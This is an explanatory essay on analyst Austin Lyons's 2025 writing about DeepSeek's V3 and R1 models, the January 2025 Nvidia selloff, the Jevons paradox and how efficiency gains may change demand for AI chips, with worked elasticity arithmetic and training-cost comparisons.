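# Austin Lyons on DeepSeek, the Jevons paradox and demand for AI computing

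## The January 2025 selloff and the Jevons paradox

The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. In January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell sharply after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released models that seemed to match the best American ones with far less computing. Executives, economists and journalists applied Jevons's idea to the chips that run artificial intelligence that month, as they considered whether cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips or increase it.

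Austin Lyons wrote four posts on DeepSeek and the chip industry in February and March 2025. He writes Chipstrat, a semiconductor newsletter, and had just become a senior analyst at the technology research firm Creative Strategies. According to Bajarin's *Creative Strategies Welcomes Austin Lyons to the Team* (2025), Lyons had been a hardware engineer at Intel and a product manager for John Deere's autonomous tractors, and he holds a master's degree in electrical engineering and an MBA.

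### What DeepSeek released, and what the market did

AI companies need computing power, or compute, for training and inference. Training produces a model, and inference is the computation the finished model does each time it answers somebody. Both run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that made Nvidia rich, so a common measure of compute is the GPU-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token.

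A company pays for a training run once, but its inference costs grow with every user and every question. Training was the expensive part for the chat models that came before 2024's "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Lyons (2025) notes in *Reasoning Models and DeepSeek, Semis Implications* that training those earlier models took thousands of GPUs, though a server with eight could run them.

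DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund used AI to make trading decisions. In late December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a chat model roughly on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, slowed-down chips made for the Chinese market. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* that industry insiders put Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at around 30 million GPU-hours, some ten times as much, and that Llama isn't obviously the better model. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 to compete with OpenAI's o1.

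A week later, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts the loss of market value at $589 billion. It was the largest one-day loss by any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) listed other companies hit by the selloff: the chip designer Broadcom, the manufacturer TSMC, TSMC's supplier ASML, and Oracle, an investor in the $500 billion Stargate data center project. Energy companies, which had expected to sell large amounts of electricity to data centers, lost more than $40 billion, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate*. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day but remained nearly 10% below the previous Friday's price.

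### The investors' argument

Spelled out, the reasoning that commentators attributed to the sellers goes something like this:

1. DeepSeek's models are about as good as the best American models.
2. DeepSeek needed only a small fraction of the compute.
3. DeepSeek has published its methods, so other companies can make the same saving.
4. Therefore the world will need fewer AI chips, and Nvidia will sell fewer.

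People disputed the second premise, sometimes fiercely. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if people will want about the same amount of AI however cheap it gets. Neuberger Berman's *Seeking Perspective On DeepSeek* described the fear that the addressable market suddenly looked a twentieth of its former size. That figure is right only if a twentyfold saving brings in no new business.

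Lee doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so its success was not clearly bad news for Nvidia, and R1 had been out for a week before Wall Street reacted. Lee admitted having no proof but thought it more plausible that someone had tipped traders off about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that Monday. The announcement did not set off a second selloff, as one would expect if the market had already taken it into account.

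The point about Nvidia chips seems weak, because investors were worried more about how many chips AI would need, and what kind, than about who made them. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Understanding AI's article, arguing that DeepSeek had managed with a limited number of older Nvidia chips, which cast doubt on the belief that had raised Nvidia's share price, that everybody needed the newest ones in bulk.

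The delay is harder to explain, especially since V3's technical report had been public for a month. Still, more than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app over the weekend before the crash, and it overtook ChatGPT on Apple's charts, which might explain why the news reached investors that Monday. The tariff theory also doesn't fit the pattern of losses well. By Lee's own figures, Nvidia's rival AMD fell only 6%, though TSMC makes its chips too. And a tariff on Taiwanese chips is not an obvious reason to sell shares in power companies. DeepSeek was probably a large part of the cause. Lyons (2025) thought so and held the older of the two models responsible, writing that February that "a lot of investors freaked out because of the V3 paper." Whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on how many traders had it in mind.

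### Jevons on coal, Nadella on AI

In the early 1860s British leaders feared that the country would run out of coal. Optimists replied that steam engines were improving so quickly that the coal would last. Jevons devoted a chapter of *The Coal Question* (1865) to rebutting this reply, and a column for engineers, Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, explains his argument. A better engine burns less coal for each turn of the wheel, so each turn costs less. Firms then find more uses for engines and buy more of them, and those engines burn coal too.

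So far this shows only that the optimists had overestimated the saving. Jevons went further and argued that the new engines would burn more coal than was saved. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that economical use of fuel meant diminished consumption, in a passage of his book quoted in Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox*. He made the same claim about iron. If blast furnaces became more efficient, the industry would build so many more of them that its total coal use would rise, even though each furnace used less.

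Economists now use the term rebound effect for the milder case, in which extra use offsets part of a saving. In a Jevons paradox, the extra use exceeds the entire saving. Planet Money reports that most economists who study modern energy markets find small rebounds. Someone who buys a more efficient car may take a few more road trips but will still burn less fuel over the car's life. The journalist David Owen is among the dissenters. He pointed to refrigeration, where efficiency helped put small fridges into hotel rooms and air conditioning into cars and homes around the world. A study of one appliance can easily miss effects that spread this widely. But Jevons was describing an economy that was industrializing rapidly, with new uses for cheap power appearing everywhere. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether demand for it will respond to efficiency as demand for coal did in 1865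 or as demand for petrol does today.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on 27 January, with a link to the Wikipedia article. As AI became more efficient and accessible, he wrote, its use would "skyrocket", making it "a commodity we just can't get enough of". TBPN Digest (2025) reports that the post went up on the Sunday, before US trading opened, so he may have been trying to prevent a fall in the market rather than responding to one. Nadella was hardly a neutral party, since Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into AI data centers. Digitopoly suggests applying the coal argument to AI by replacing coal with GPUs and turns of the wheel with runs of an algorithm.

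Lyons predicted, though, that people would use more AI. Jevons's paradox is about how much coal is used, so for AI it is about how many chips are needed. Almost anyone would expect people to use more AI when it gets cheaper, and they could do so while needing fewer chips.

### When does cheaper AI need more compute?

At least in a simple model, the answer depends only on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by one percent. In this model, the elasticity, e, is the same at every price.

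Now suppose that a new technique cuts the compute needed for each token by a factor g, and that the price of a token falls by the same factor. With constant elasticity, the number of tokens people buy is proportional to the price raised to the power −e. Dividing the price by g therefore multiplies the number of tokens by g^e. But each token now takes only 1/g as much compute as before. Putting the two together:

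new compute = old compute × g^e × (1/g) = old compute × g^(e−1)

If e is below 1 the exponent is negative and total compute falls. If e is above 1, total compute rises, and that is the Jevons paradox. Here is what happens when a model becomes four times as efficient (g = 4):

| Elasticity e | Tokens bought | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls to a quarter |
| 0.5 | double | halves |
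| 1 | four times as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | eight times as many | doubles |

The top row shows the investors' argument with its unstated premise included. The row for 0.5 is a problem for Nadella's argument, because use of AI doubles but the compute behind it still halves. Larger savings make compute rise or fall by more. With the twentyfold saving that alarmed the market, an elasticity of 0.5 would cut compute by 78%, while an elasticity of 1.5 would multiply it by about four and a half.

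Low elasticities are not unusual. Planet Money gives the example of farming, from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which the resource used more efficiently is labor instead of coal. Machines made each farm worker far more productive and food became cheaper, but people can eat only so much. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from about 40% around 1900 to under 2% now.

The formula holds only if sellers pass the whole saving on to users. Suppose efficiency improves fourfold but providers, wanting better margins, only halve the price. At an elasticity of 1.5, people buy about 2.8 times as many tokens, each needing a quarter of the compute, so total compute drops by 29%. In the table, the same elasticity doubled compute. Compute would grow in this example only if elasticity were above 2. Competition forces prices down towards costs, and DeepSeek added a good deal of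 competition by giving its models away.

The formula also leaves out everything else that might shift demand. Models improve, companies find uses for them, and software makers build them into products, all of which would increase token sales even if the price stayed the same. This makes the paradox hard to confirm from sales data. If chip sales rise after an efficiency gain, demand may be elastic, or it may have been growing anyway and the gain may have slowed that growth.

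The formula suits inference better than training because tokens have a price and millions of buyers. A training run has one buyer, the company that wants the model. If the run gets cheaper, the company can keep the saving or spend it on a better model. Its choice depends on how much a better model is worth to it, which is hard to infer from the price of a token.

### Compute, spending and Nvidia's share

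Even if demand turns out to be elastic and the world uses more compute, Nvidia's investors may still have had reason to worry, because the compute that AI uses, the money that buyers spend on chips, and Nvidia's share of that money can move separately. People in the debate tend to conflate the three.

Spending on compute depends on its price as well as the amount used. Lyons points out that Nvidia is constantly raising the performance it delivers per dollar. If the world used twice as much compute and paid half as much per unit, chipmakers' revenue would stay the same.

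At the time of the selloff, Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for AI computing in data centers, according to Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*. Its best GPUs were designed mainly for training large models, and its lead in inference was smaller. AMD and the startup Groq claimed to run finished models faster and on less power, and Google and Amazon were making their own chips. So if cheap models moved most AI computing from training to inference, total demand could soar while Nvidia's share shrank. But if its share fell from 80% to 60% while the market doubled, Nvidia's revenue would still rise by half. Kahn thought this sort of outcome was quite possible.

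Profit is less certain than revenue. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) doubted that demand for AI would grow as much as the technology companies hoped. It also described what it saw as a deeper problem for them: their share prices rested on the expectation of near-monopoly profits, and DeepSeek was a sign that the market would be more competitive than that. A Jevons paradox in compute would not protect those profits from competition.

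Share prices are a poor gauge of demand for chips. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year before, yet its shares fell 23% the same week (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Its chief executive had resigned over a personal scandal, interest rates were high, and on the Friday news broke that regulators were scrutinizing the company's accounts. Nvidia lost about $900 billion in market value that week (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*), even though it was selling more than it had in January 2025.

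## Lyons on reasoning models and demand for chips, February 2025

Lyons blamed V3 for the selloff but wrote about R1 first because he thought it could upend OpenAI's business model. In his 10 February post, he argues that reasoning models need far more compute at inference than earlier models, and that DeepSeek's efficiency removes none of the reasons to buy AI chips.

### Twenty seconds on eight GPUs

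OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Lyons says that until then all demand for GPUs came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. "All" is too strong, since chatbots with millions of users also need chips, and he concedes that a company with many simultaneous users must add servers. His narrower claim that only the few companies training large models from scratch had a reason to buy 10,000 GPUs holds up better.

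A reasoning model fits on an eight-GPU server, as earlier models did, but a single request might now keep that server busy for 20 seconds while the model writes out its intermediate steps. OpenAI had found that accuracy rises with the time spent on these steps, an effect known as test-time scaling. The provider runs the same model for longer, and can adjust how long for each request or customer.

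Eight GPUs working for 20 seconds on a single request would use 160 GPU-seconds, which costs about nine cents at $2 per GPU-hour. The real cost is much lower because a server works on many requests at once. Even so, if each answer takes ten times as long to write, the server finishes a tenth as many in a day, and a provider with the same traffic needs about ten times as many servers.

Ten times as many tokens is a realistic figure for hard questions. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and GPT-4o on the same problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. GPT-4o generated an average of 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7% of the problems. R1 generated 8,793 tokens of reasoning, about twelve times as many, and solved 61.8%.

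Extra compute had improved the older kind of model much less. On AIME 2024, a math exam for strong high-school students, GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one attempt at each problem and 13.4% when researchers took its most common answer from 64 attempts. R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt. These results are good evidence for Lyons's claim that reasoning models opened a new use for chips.

Most questions are easier than competition mathematics, though. R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens to answer 1 + 1, and Lyons advises against using a reasoning model to look up the capital of Spain. The effect on total demand therefore depends on what share of questions need long reasoning. If one question in ten goes to a reasoning model and takes twelve times as many tokens as before, the total number of tokens slightly more than doubles.

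### What the price gap shows

Lyons cites OpenAI's prices as further evidence of heavy GPU use. The reasoning model o3-mini cost 7.3 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, its small chat counterpart. But this ratio can't measure how much longer o3-mini runs, because customers already pay for longer answers by buying more tokens, including those for reasoning they never see.

Suppose GPT-4o mini answers a question in 500 tokens and o3-mini takes 5,000. The customer then pays 73 times as much for o3-mini's answer, because it uses ten times as many tokens and each costs 7.3 times as much. The answer takes ten times as much compute if both models need the same compute per token, or 73 times as much if the whole difference in price per token comes from compute. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the actual ratio can't be worked out from prices alone, and it could fall outside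 this range.

DeepSeek's models are easier to compare. V3 and R1 share an architecture, and both use 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token. A token from R1 therefore takes about as much compute as one from V3, though slightly more late in a long answer, when there is more earlier text to process. Reasoning adds compute mainly by making answers longer. If the same is true of OpenAI's pair, much of the 7.3-fold price difference was profit margin, which competitors could remove without changing the number of chips needed to produce an answer.

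### Three scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's performance improves as more compute goes into it. Lyons counts three for reasoning models, and gives a reason why DeepSeek's work leaves each one intact:

1. **Pretraining.** More efficient training means that a data center with 10,000 GPUs can produce a more capable model than it could before.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** Models reason better after more compute has gone into a later stage of training, in which they practice on problems and earn rewards for good answers. DeepSeek has published its method, so other labs will run this stage too.
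3. **Inference.** More labs will have reasoning models, so more of these models will be running and using compute.

The first of these is the weakest. Lyons quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said the supply of training data had peaked because "there's only one internet". Lyons agrees that data is the main bottleneck but replies that the industry won't want to stay at its present level of intelligence. He is no doubt right, but wanting a better model doesn't produce more text. If data is what limits a lab, a more efficient training run may leave it with idle GPUs, unless it can use them for a larger model or for reinforcement learning. In a conversation with Jay Goldberg on the podcast The Circuit, Lyons discussed how DeepSeek had shown that many ways of improving models remained. That is a better reply, though some of those improvements might need little extra compute.

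The other two reasons depend on a claim about the number of labs. Lyons thinks R1 showed that a lab can develop a reasoning model "without requiring deep pockets". Whether he is right depends on how DeepSeek made R1.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo and colleagues began with V3's base model, which had only been pretrained, and trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them by comparing mathematical results with known solutions or running code against tests. No human had to write worked examples of good reasoning.

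The program rewarded each answer according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero was also rewarded for using the required format. Over 10,400 rounds of training, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer because longer reasoning more often led to the right result.

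R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so for R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 samples of reasoning, added 200,000 samples of other writing, trained on all of them, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

Lyons inferred from the small number of starting examples that the data was cheap to gather. According to a later version of the paper, R1-Zero, the training data and R1 together took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what V3's training took. At $2 an hour, that cost $294,000. Other labs did adopt the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes R1's training as the de facto reference implementation for reasoning models built with reinforcement learning.

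The $294,000 doesn't include the cost of the base model, and the method needs a good one. When DeepSeek's researchers first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer and didn't improve meaningfully on AIME. The researchers saw large gains only in models with 32 billion parameters or more, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did better in a later experiment. A lab without a strong base model could download V3's, so Lyons's claim is right as long as somebody keeps giving such models away.

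But because this training takes little compute, each new lab also adds little demand for chips. If a hundred labs repeated R1's training in full, they would use about 15 million GPU-hours in total, around half of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Reinforcement learning could become a large source of demand only if labs ran it at a much greater scale than DeepSeek did.

Labs can also train a small model on R1's outputs, a method called distillation. Guo and colleagues tried both distillation and reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the one trained with reinforcement learning, and needed far less compute. They thought that advancing beyond the limits of human intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. However, a lab content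 to follow the leaders can avoid most of that expense, so publishing R1 may well have increased demand for inference more than demand for training.

### Reasoning on a laptop

Lyons considered distillation the most important innovation in the R1 paper, because distilled models can be small enough to run on a laptop or phone. *DeepSeek Pulls Forward Copilot+ PC adoption* (Lyons, 2025), published a week earlier, discussed what this meant for Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's name for Windows computers with a fast built-in AI processor. He had been skeptical of predictions that sales of AI PCs would boom in 2024, because models that fitted on a PC were slow and not very capable, and people could use better ones over the internet. DeepSeek's small models persuaded him that AI on devices was coming sooner than he had expected.

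Lyons imagines an assistant that copies figures from eight photographed receipts into a spreadsheet and has to decide what to do about one that is illegible. It would generate many intermediate tokens, so it would probably be slow, and people would want PCs with more memory and faster processors. This would also increase demand for chips, but mostly for chips from companies such as Qualcomm and Intel.

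The first model Microsoft adapted had 1.5 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Running Distilled DeepSeek R1 models locally on Copilot+ PCs* (2025) reported that, for prompts of fewer than 64 tokens, the model produced its first token after 130 milliseconds and then wrote 16 tokens a second. Lyons liked the short wait for the first token but was unimpressed by the writing speed. He also thought the limit on prompt length made the test useless, because a chatbot rereads the earlier conversation with each new message and soon passes 64 tokens. Microsoft had compressed the model to save memory and power, and offered one sample answer as evidence that the quality had not dropped. Lyons pointed out that the company could have cherry-picked that answer.

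On the day he published, Microsoft announced better figures of less than 70 milliseconds to the first token, still for short prompts, and 25 to 40 tokens a second. Even at 40 tokens a second, an answer as long as R1's average on the competition problems would take nearly four minutes, compared with nine minutes at 16 tokens a second.

Lyons described the distilled models as roughly comparable to o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model of 2024. Scores from Guo and colleagues bear him out for the larger ones:

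| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 60.0% | 53.8% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The model that Microsoft put on PCs first scored well below o1-mini on all three tests. The 14-billion-parameter version, which Microsoft promised for later, scored about the same as o1-mini.

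If small models get good enough, laptops could answer questions that data centers now handle. Lyons asked whether local AI might cannibalize Microsoft's cloud services. The same question matters for Nvidia, because total use of AI compute, including on laptops and phones, could rise while the part that runs on data center GPUs shrinks. If devices came to process half of all tokens, total use would have to double to keep data centers as busy as before.

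PCs did not change that quickly. In July 2025 Futurum Group (2025), a market research firm, found that most AI features still ran in the cloud and that buyers felt little pressure to pay extra for a full Copilot+ machine. A year later, the startup PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54 gigabytes to under 4, small enough for an iPhone 15, according to Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB*. The model has about eighteen times as many parameters as Microsoft's first DeepSeek model. Compression reduced its performance by a few percentage points, mostly in recalling facts, according to *PrismML fits 27B model on iPhone*.

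Apple planned a 20-billion-parameter model, which uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, for its newer phones and Macs in autumn 2026. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* notes that three other models in the same family run on servers. Apple seems to expect to split the work between devices and servers. If the easier questions move to phones, data centers will lose a smaller share of their computing work than of their questions.

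### Useful compute and purchased compute

Even if all three scaling laws hold, that doesn't mean anyone will buy more chips. Suppose a lab with 10,000 GPUs learns to get four times as much work out of each one. It can train a better model on all 10,000, or the same model on 2,500. A scaling law helps the lab predict how much better the better model would be, but not whether the improvement is worth the money.

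The same goes for inference. R1's score on AIME 2024 rises from 79.8% to 86.7% if it answers each question 64 times and only the most common answer counts. More compute still helps, but few customers would pay 64 times as much for seven percentage points.

Lyons sums up the effect of efficiency as "more intelligence output for the same dollar input". That is compatible with flat spending, in which case Nvidia sells as many chips as before if chip prices stay the same. Flat spending corresponds to e = 1 in the formula for elasticity. Lyons notes that efficiency gains are nothing new for Nvidia. Its sales still grew, though perhaps for other reasons.

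Lyons's argument about reasoning is stronger, and it doesn't depend on falling prices. Longer answers need more compute, and OpenAI had begun selling models that produce them months before R1 appeared. How much longer answers offset an efficiency gain depends on the size of the gain. With a fourfold gain, an answer with twelve times as many tokens still needs three times the compute. With the twentyfold gain that alarmed investors, the same answer needs 40% less compute than before, and total compute falls unless people ask many more questions.

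Lyons does not estimate how many more they would ask, which depends on the elasticity of demand, in the open parts of his posts. Those parts never name the Jevons paradox either, and he reserves further implications for subscribers. His conclusion depends on people spending more in total when each unit of AI gets cheaper, which *Three takeaways from DeepSeek's big week* says "remains to be seen". This would have been hard to estimate in February 2025. Future demand for tokens depends on what models will be able to do and how quickly people adopt them, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes both as hard to forecast.

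## Lyons on what DeepSeek's training cost showed, February and March 2025

The $5.6 million figure that alarmed investors comes from a small table in V3's technical report. On 11 March, Lyons argued in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (2025) that investors had compared it with numbers from American labs that may have measured something else. He also explained how DeepSeek had made its savings, building on a 24 February post about its previous model, V2.

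### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the cost into three stages:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Lyons describes this as only the compute cost of the final training run. DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. During post-training, V3 also learned from a model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model. The $5.6 million is itself notional because DeepSeek did not rent its servers, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

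Ben Thompson made the same point before Lyons, in his newsletter Stratechery on the day of the selloff, and Bank of America called the figure "misleading" that week, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That word seems harsh on DeepSeek, which had stated the exclusions plainly.

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are believable. Thompson estimated that V3 needs 333 billion operations per token and that 2,048 H800s can perform at most 3.97 billion billion operations a second. At that speed, processing 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 14 days, or 707,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported nearly four times as many for pretraining, so its chips ran at about 27% of their maximum speed, which is not suspiciously high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, about 10% below what DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can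 check the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

R1's cost of $294,000 became public in September 2025, when Nature published the peer-reviewed version of its paper. Text above Scientific American's article *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said that DeepSeek had made the model "for $300,000". This repeats the investors' mistake on a smaller scale, because the $294,000 leaves out the base model, as the article explains. Including the base model brings the total to just under $5.9 million. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company also ran preparatory experiments on a smaller model with older chips, which the $294,000 leaves out.

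### The American figures

When someone at an MIT event asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, he said it had cost more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that current models cost about $100 million and that some then in training would cost closer to $1 billion. Neither explained which costs he was including. Lyons notes that Altman could have meant the final run alone, since 30,000 GPUs at $3 an hour for 50 days would cost $108 million. Or he could have included failed runs, data and salaries.

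Lyons's arithmetic is right, but his example of 36 million GPU-hours doesn't help his case much. If Altman meant the cost of the training run alone, then comparing GPT-4 with V3 is fair, and V3 took about a thirteenth of the chip time. The comparison is the "apples-to-oranges" one Lyons describes only if Altman meant the whole cost of development. Even then the gap may be large, though the true ratio is unknown. Lyons quotes an estimate by Epoch AI that hardware makes up 47% to 67% of the cost of developing a model. On that estimate, hardware would account for at least $47 million of the $100 million, more than eight times DeepSeek's figure, although some of it may have been used for experiments.

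He is more persuasive on why the two sides would choose different numbers. A large figure helps an American lab that depends on venture capital to scare off competitors, recruit staff and justify raising more money. DeepSeek funded itself and had limited access to chips, so a small figure signalled to prospective engineers that it competed on talent.

By early 2025, though, Anthropic also had a reason to quote a smaller number. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Anthropic later said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost tens of millions. Lyons treats these as the figures to compare with V3's $5.6 million and concedes that they are still much higher. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 3.6 to 9 times as much to train as V3.

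Amodei thought a gap of this size was ordinary. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote in January 2025, so he expected a model as good as Sonnet to be three to four times cheaper by then. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of about two, so a model like V3 ought to cost up to eight times less. On those assumptions, V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. But the fourfold rate and the factor of two are both guesses by the head of a rival company. His team's published estimate from 2020 was 1.68-fold a year, though it counted only better algorithms.

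DeepSeek may also have benefited from work that others paid for. Thompson thought DeepSeek had probably trained V3 on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web data would include some AI-generated text. If such text helped, V3's cost is weaker evidence of how cheaply a lab could have built the first model of that quality.

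### Using less of the model for each token

DeepSeek did cut the cost of training, and much of the saving began with V2, the subject of *DeepSeek MoE & V2* (Lyons, 2025). V2 is a mixture of experts, a design that splits layers of a model into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses a router to pick a few of them for each token. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral announced in December 2023, has eight experts in each such layer and uses two for each token.

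DeepSeek made its experts smaller and more numerous, so that the router could combine them more precisely. It also kept a few switched on for every token. These shared experts hold common knowledge, which the others then don't have to duplicate. Each DeepSeek model used a smaller share of its parameters than the one before, as figures from Lyons, the V3 report and Mohanty (2025), in *The DeepSeek Series*, show:

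| Model | Total parameters | Used for each token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. *How DeepSeek Did It* gives 2,448 billion operations per token for training Llama and 250 billion for V3, a lower count than Thompson's. The nearly tenfold difference is about the same as the gap in GPU-hours between the two models. If they trained on similar amounts of text, most of V3's advantage over Llama came from doing less arithmetic. V3's design doesn't save memory in the same way, because the chips must still hold every expert in case the router picks it.

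V2's other main innovation does save memory. As a language model writes, it refers back to earlier tokens, and it stores a set of numbers for each one (the key-value cache) so it doesn't have to recompute them. V2 stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. Lyons puts the reduction at 93%. V3 uses the same method and needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 9 gigabytes instead of 66. A server can use the freed memory to answer more people at once.

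### Keeping the chips busy

For V3, DeepSeek also performed most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16 bits. The danger is rounding error. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so scaling a large group of numbers to fit one huge value can round the small ones to zero. To limit rounding error, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, moved running totals into a 32-bit format at short intervals, and kept sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

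Spreading experts across many GPUs also meant that tokens had to travel between them, and DeepSeek found that this communication would take about as long as computation. Its DualPipe method overlaps the two, so a chip works on one batch of data while another is in transit. When the two take equally long, overlapping them completely halves the total time. DeepSeek also sent each token to no more than four servers, because connections within a server were about three times as fast as those between servers.

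Lyons thinks that US export controls forced DeepSeek into this work, because the H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the version sold elsewhere. Amodei disagrees, saying that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American labs and simply had talented engineers. Either way, the communication tricks would help a lab with faster connections less, while 8-bit arithmetic and mixture of experts should help almost anyone. Lyons also complains that labs often get only 30–40% of the performance they paid for. A lab at 40% could therefore improve at most 2.5-fold by keeping its chips busier.

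### PTX and Nvidia's software advantage

DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to manage communication, and wrote some of the code for them in PTX. Programmers usually write for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, which a compiler turns into PTX, a lower-level language, and then into instructions for a particular chip. CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips, so companies that have built their software on it are reluctant to switch. A claim went viral that DeepSeek's use of PTX had ended this advantage for Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's AI breakthrough bypasses industry-standard CUDA for some functions* was more careful.

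Lyons found the viral claim absurd. PTX is Nvidia's own language, and writing in it by hand is a way to get more performance from Nvidia's chips. He is right, and a company that writes PTX by hand has, if anything, more work to redo before it can use another company's chips.

Nvidia's advantage isn't necessarily permanent, since rivals can improve their own software. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced within hours that it had adapted its Ascend chips and its equivalent of CUDA to run the model, the South China Morning Post reported. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested V4 on chips from several makers. Nvidia's software still gave it an early advantage, as two popular open-source programs ran V4 on its chips from the first day, while AMD's MI355X produced only one or two tokens a second for each user. AMD's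 engineers then closed much of the gap by increasing throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, although in June they still couldn't split the work of running V4 across several servers.

### Why Mixtral caused no alarm

Lyons writes that Mixtral's launch "surprisingly" didn't cause alarm about demand for AI chips. He has a point, because efficient models were not new in January 2025. Mixture of experts, the principle behind much of V3's saving, was already public. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces its use in language models back to GShard, a Google translation system of 2020, and concludes that V3's design built on earlier work.

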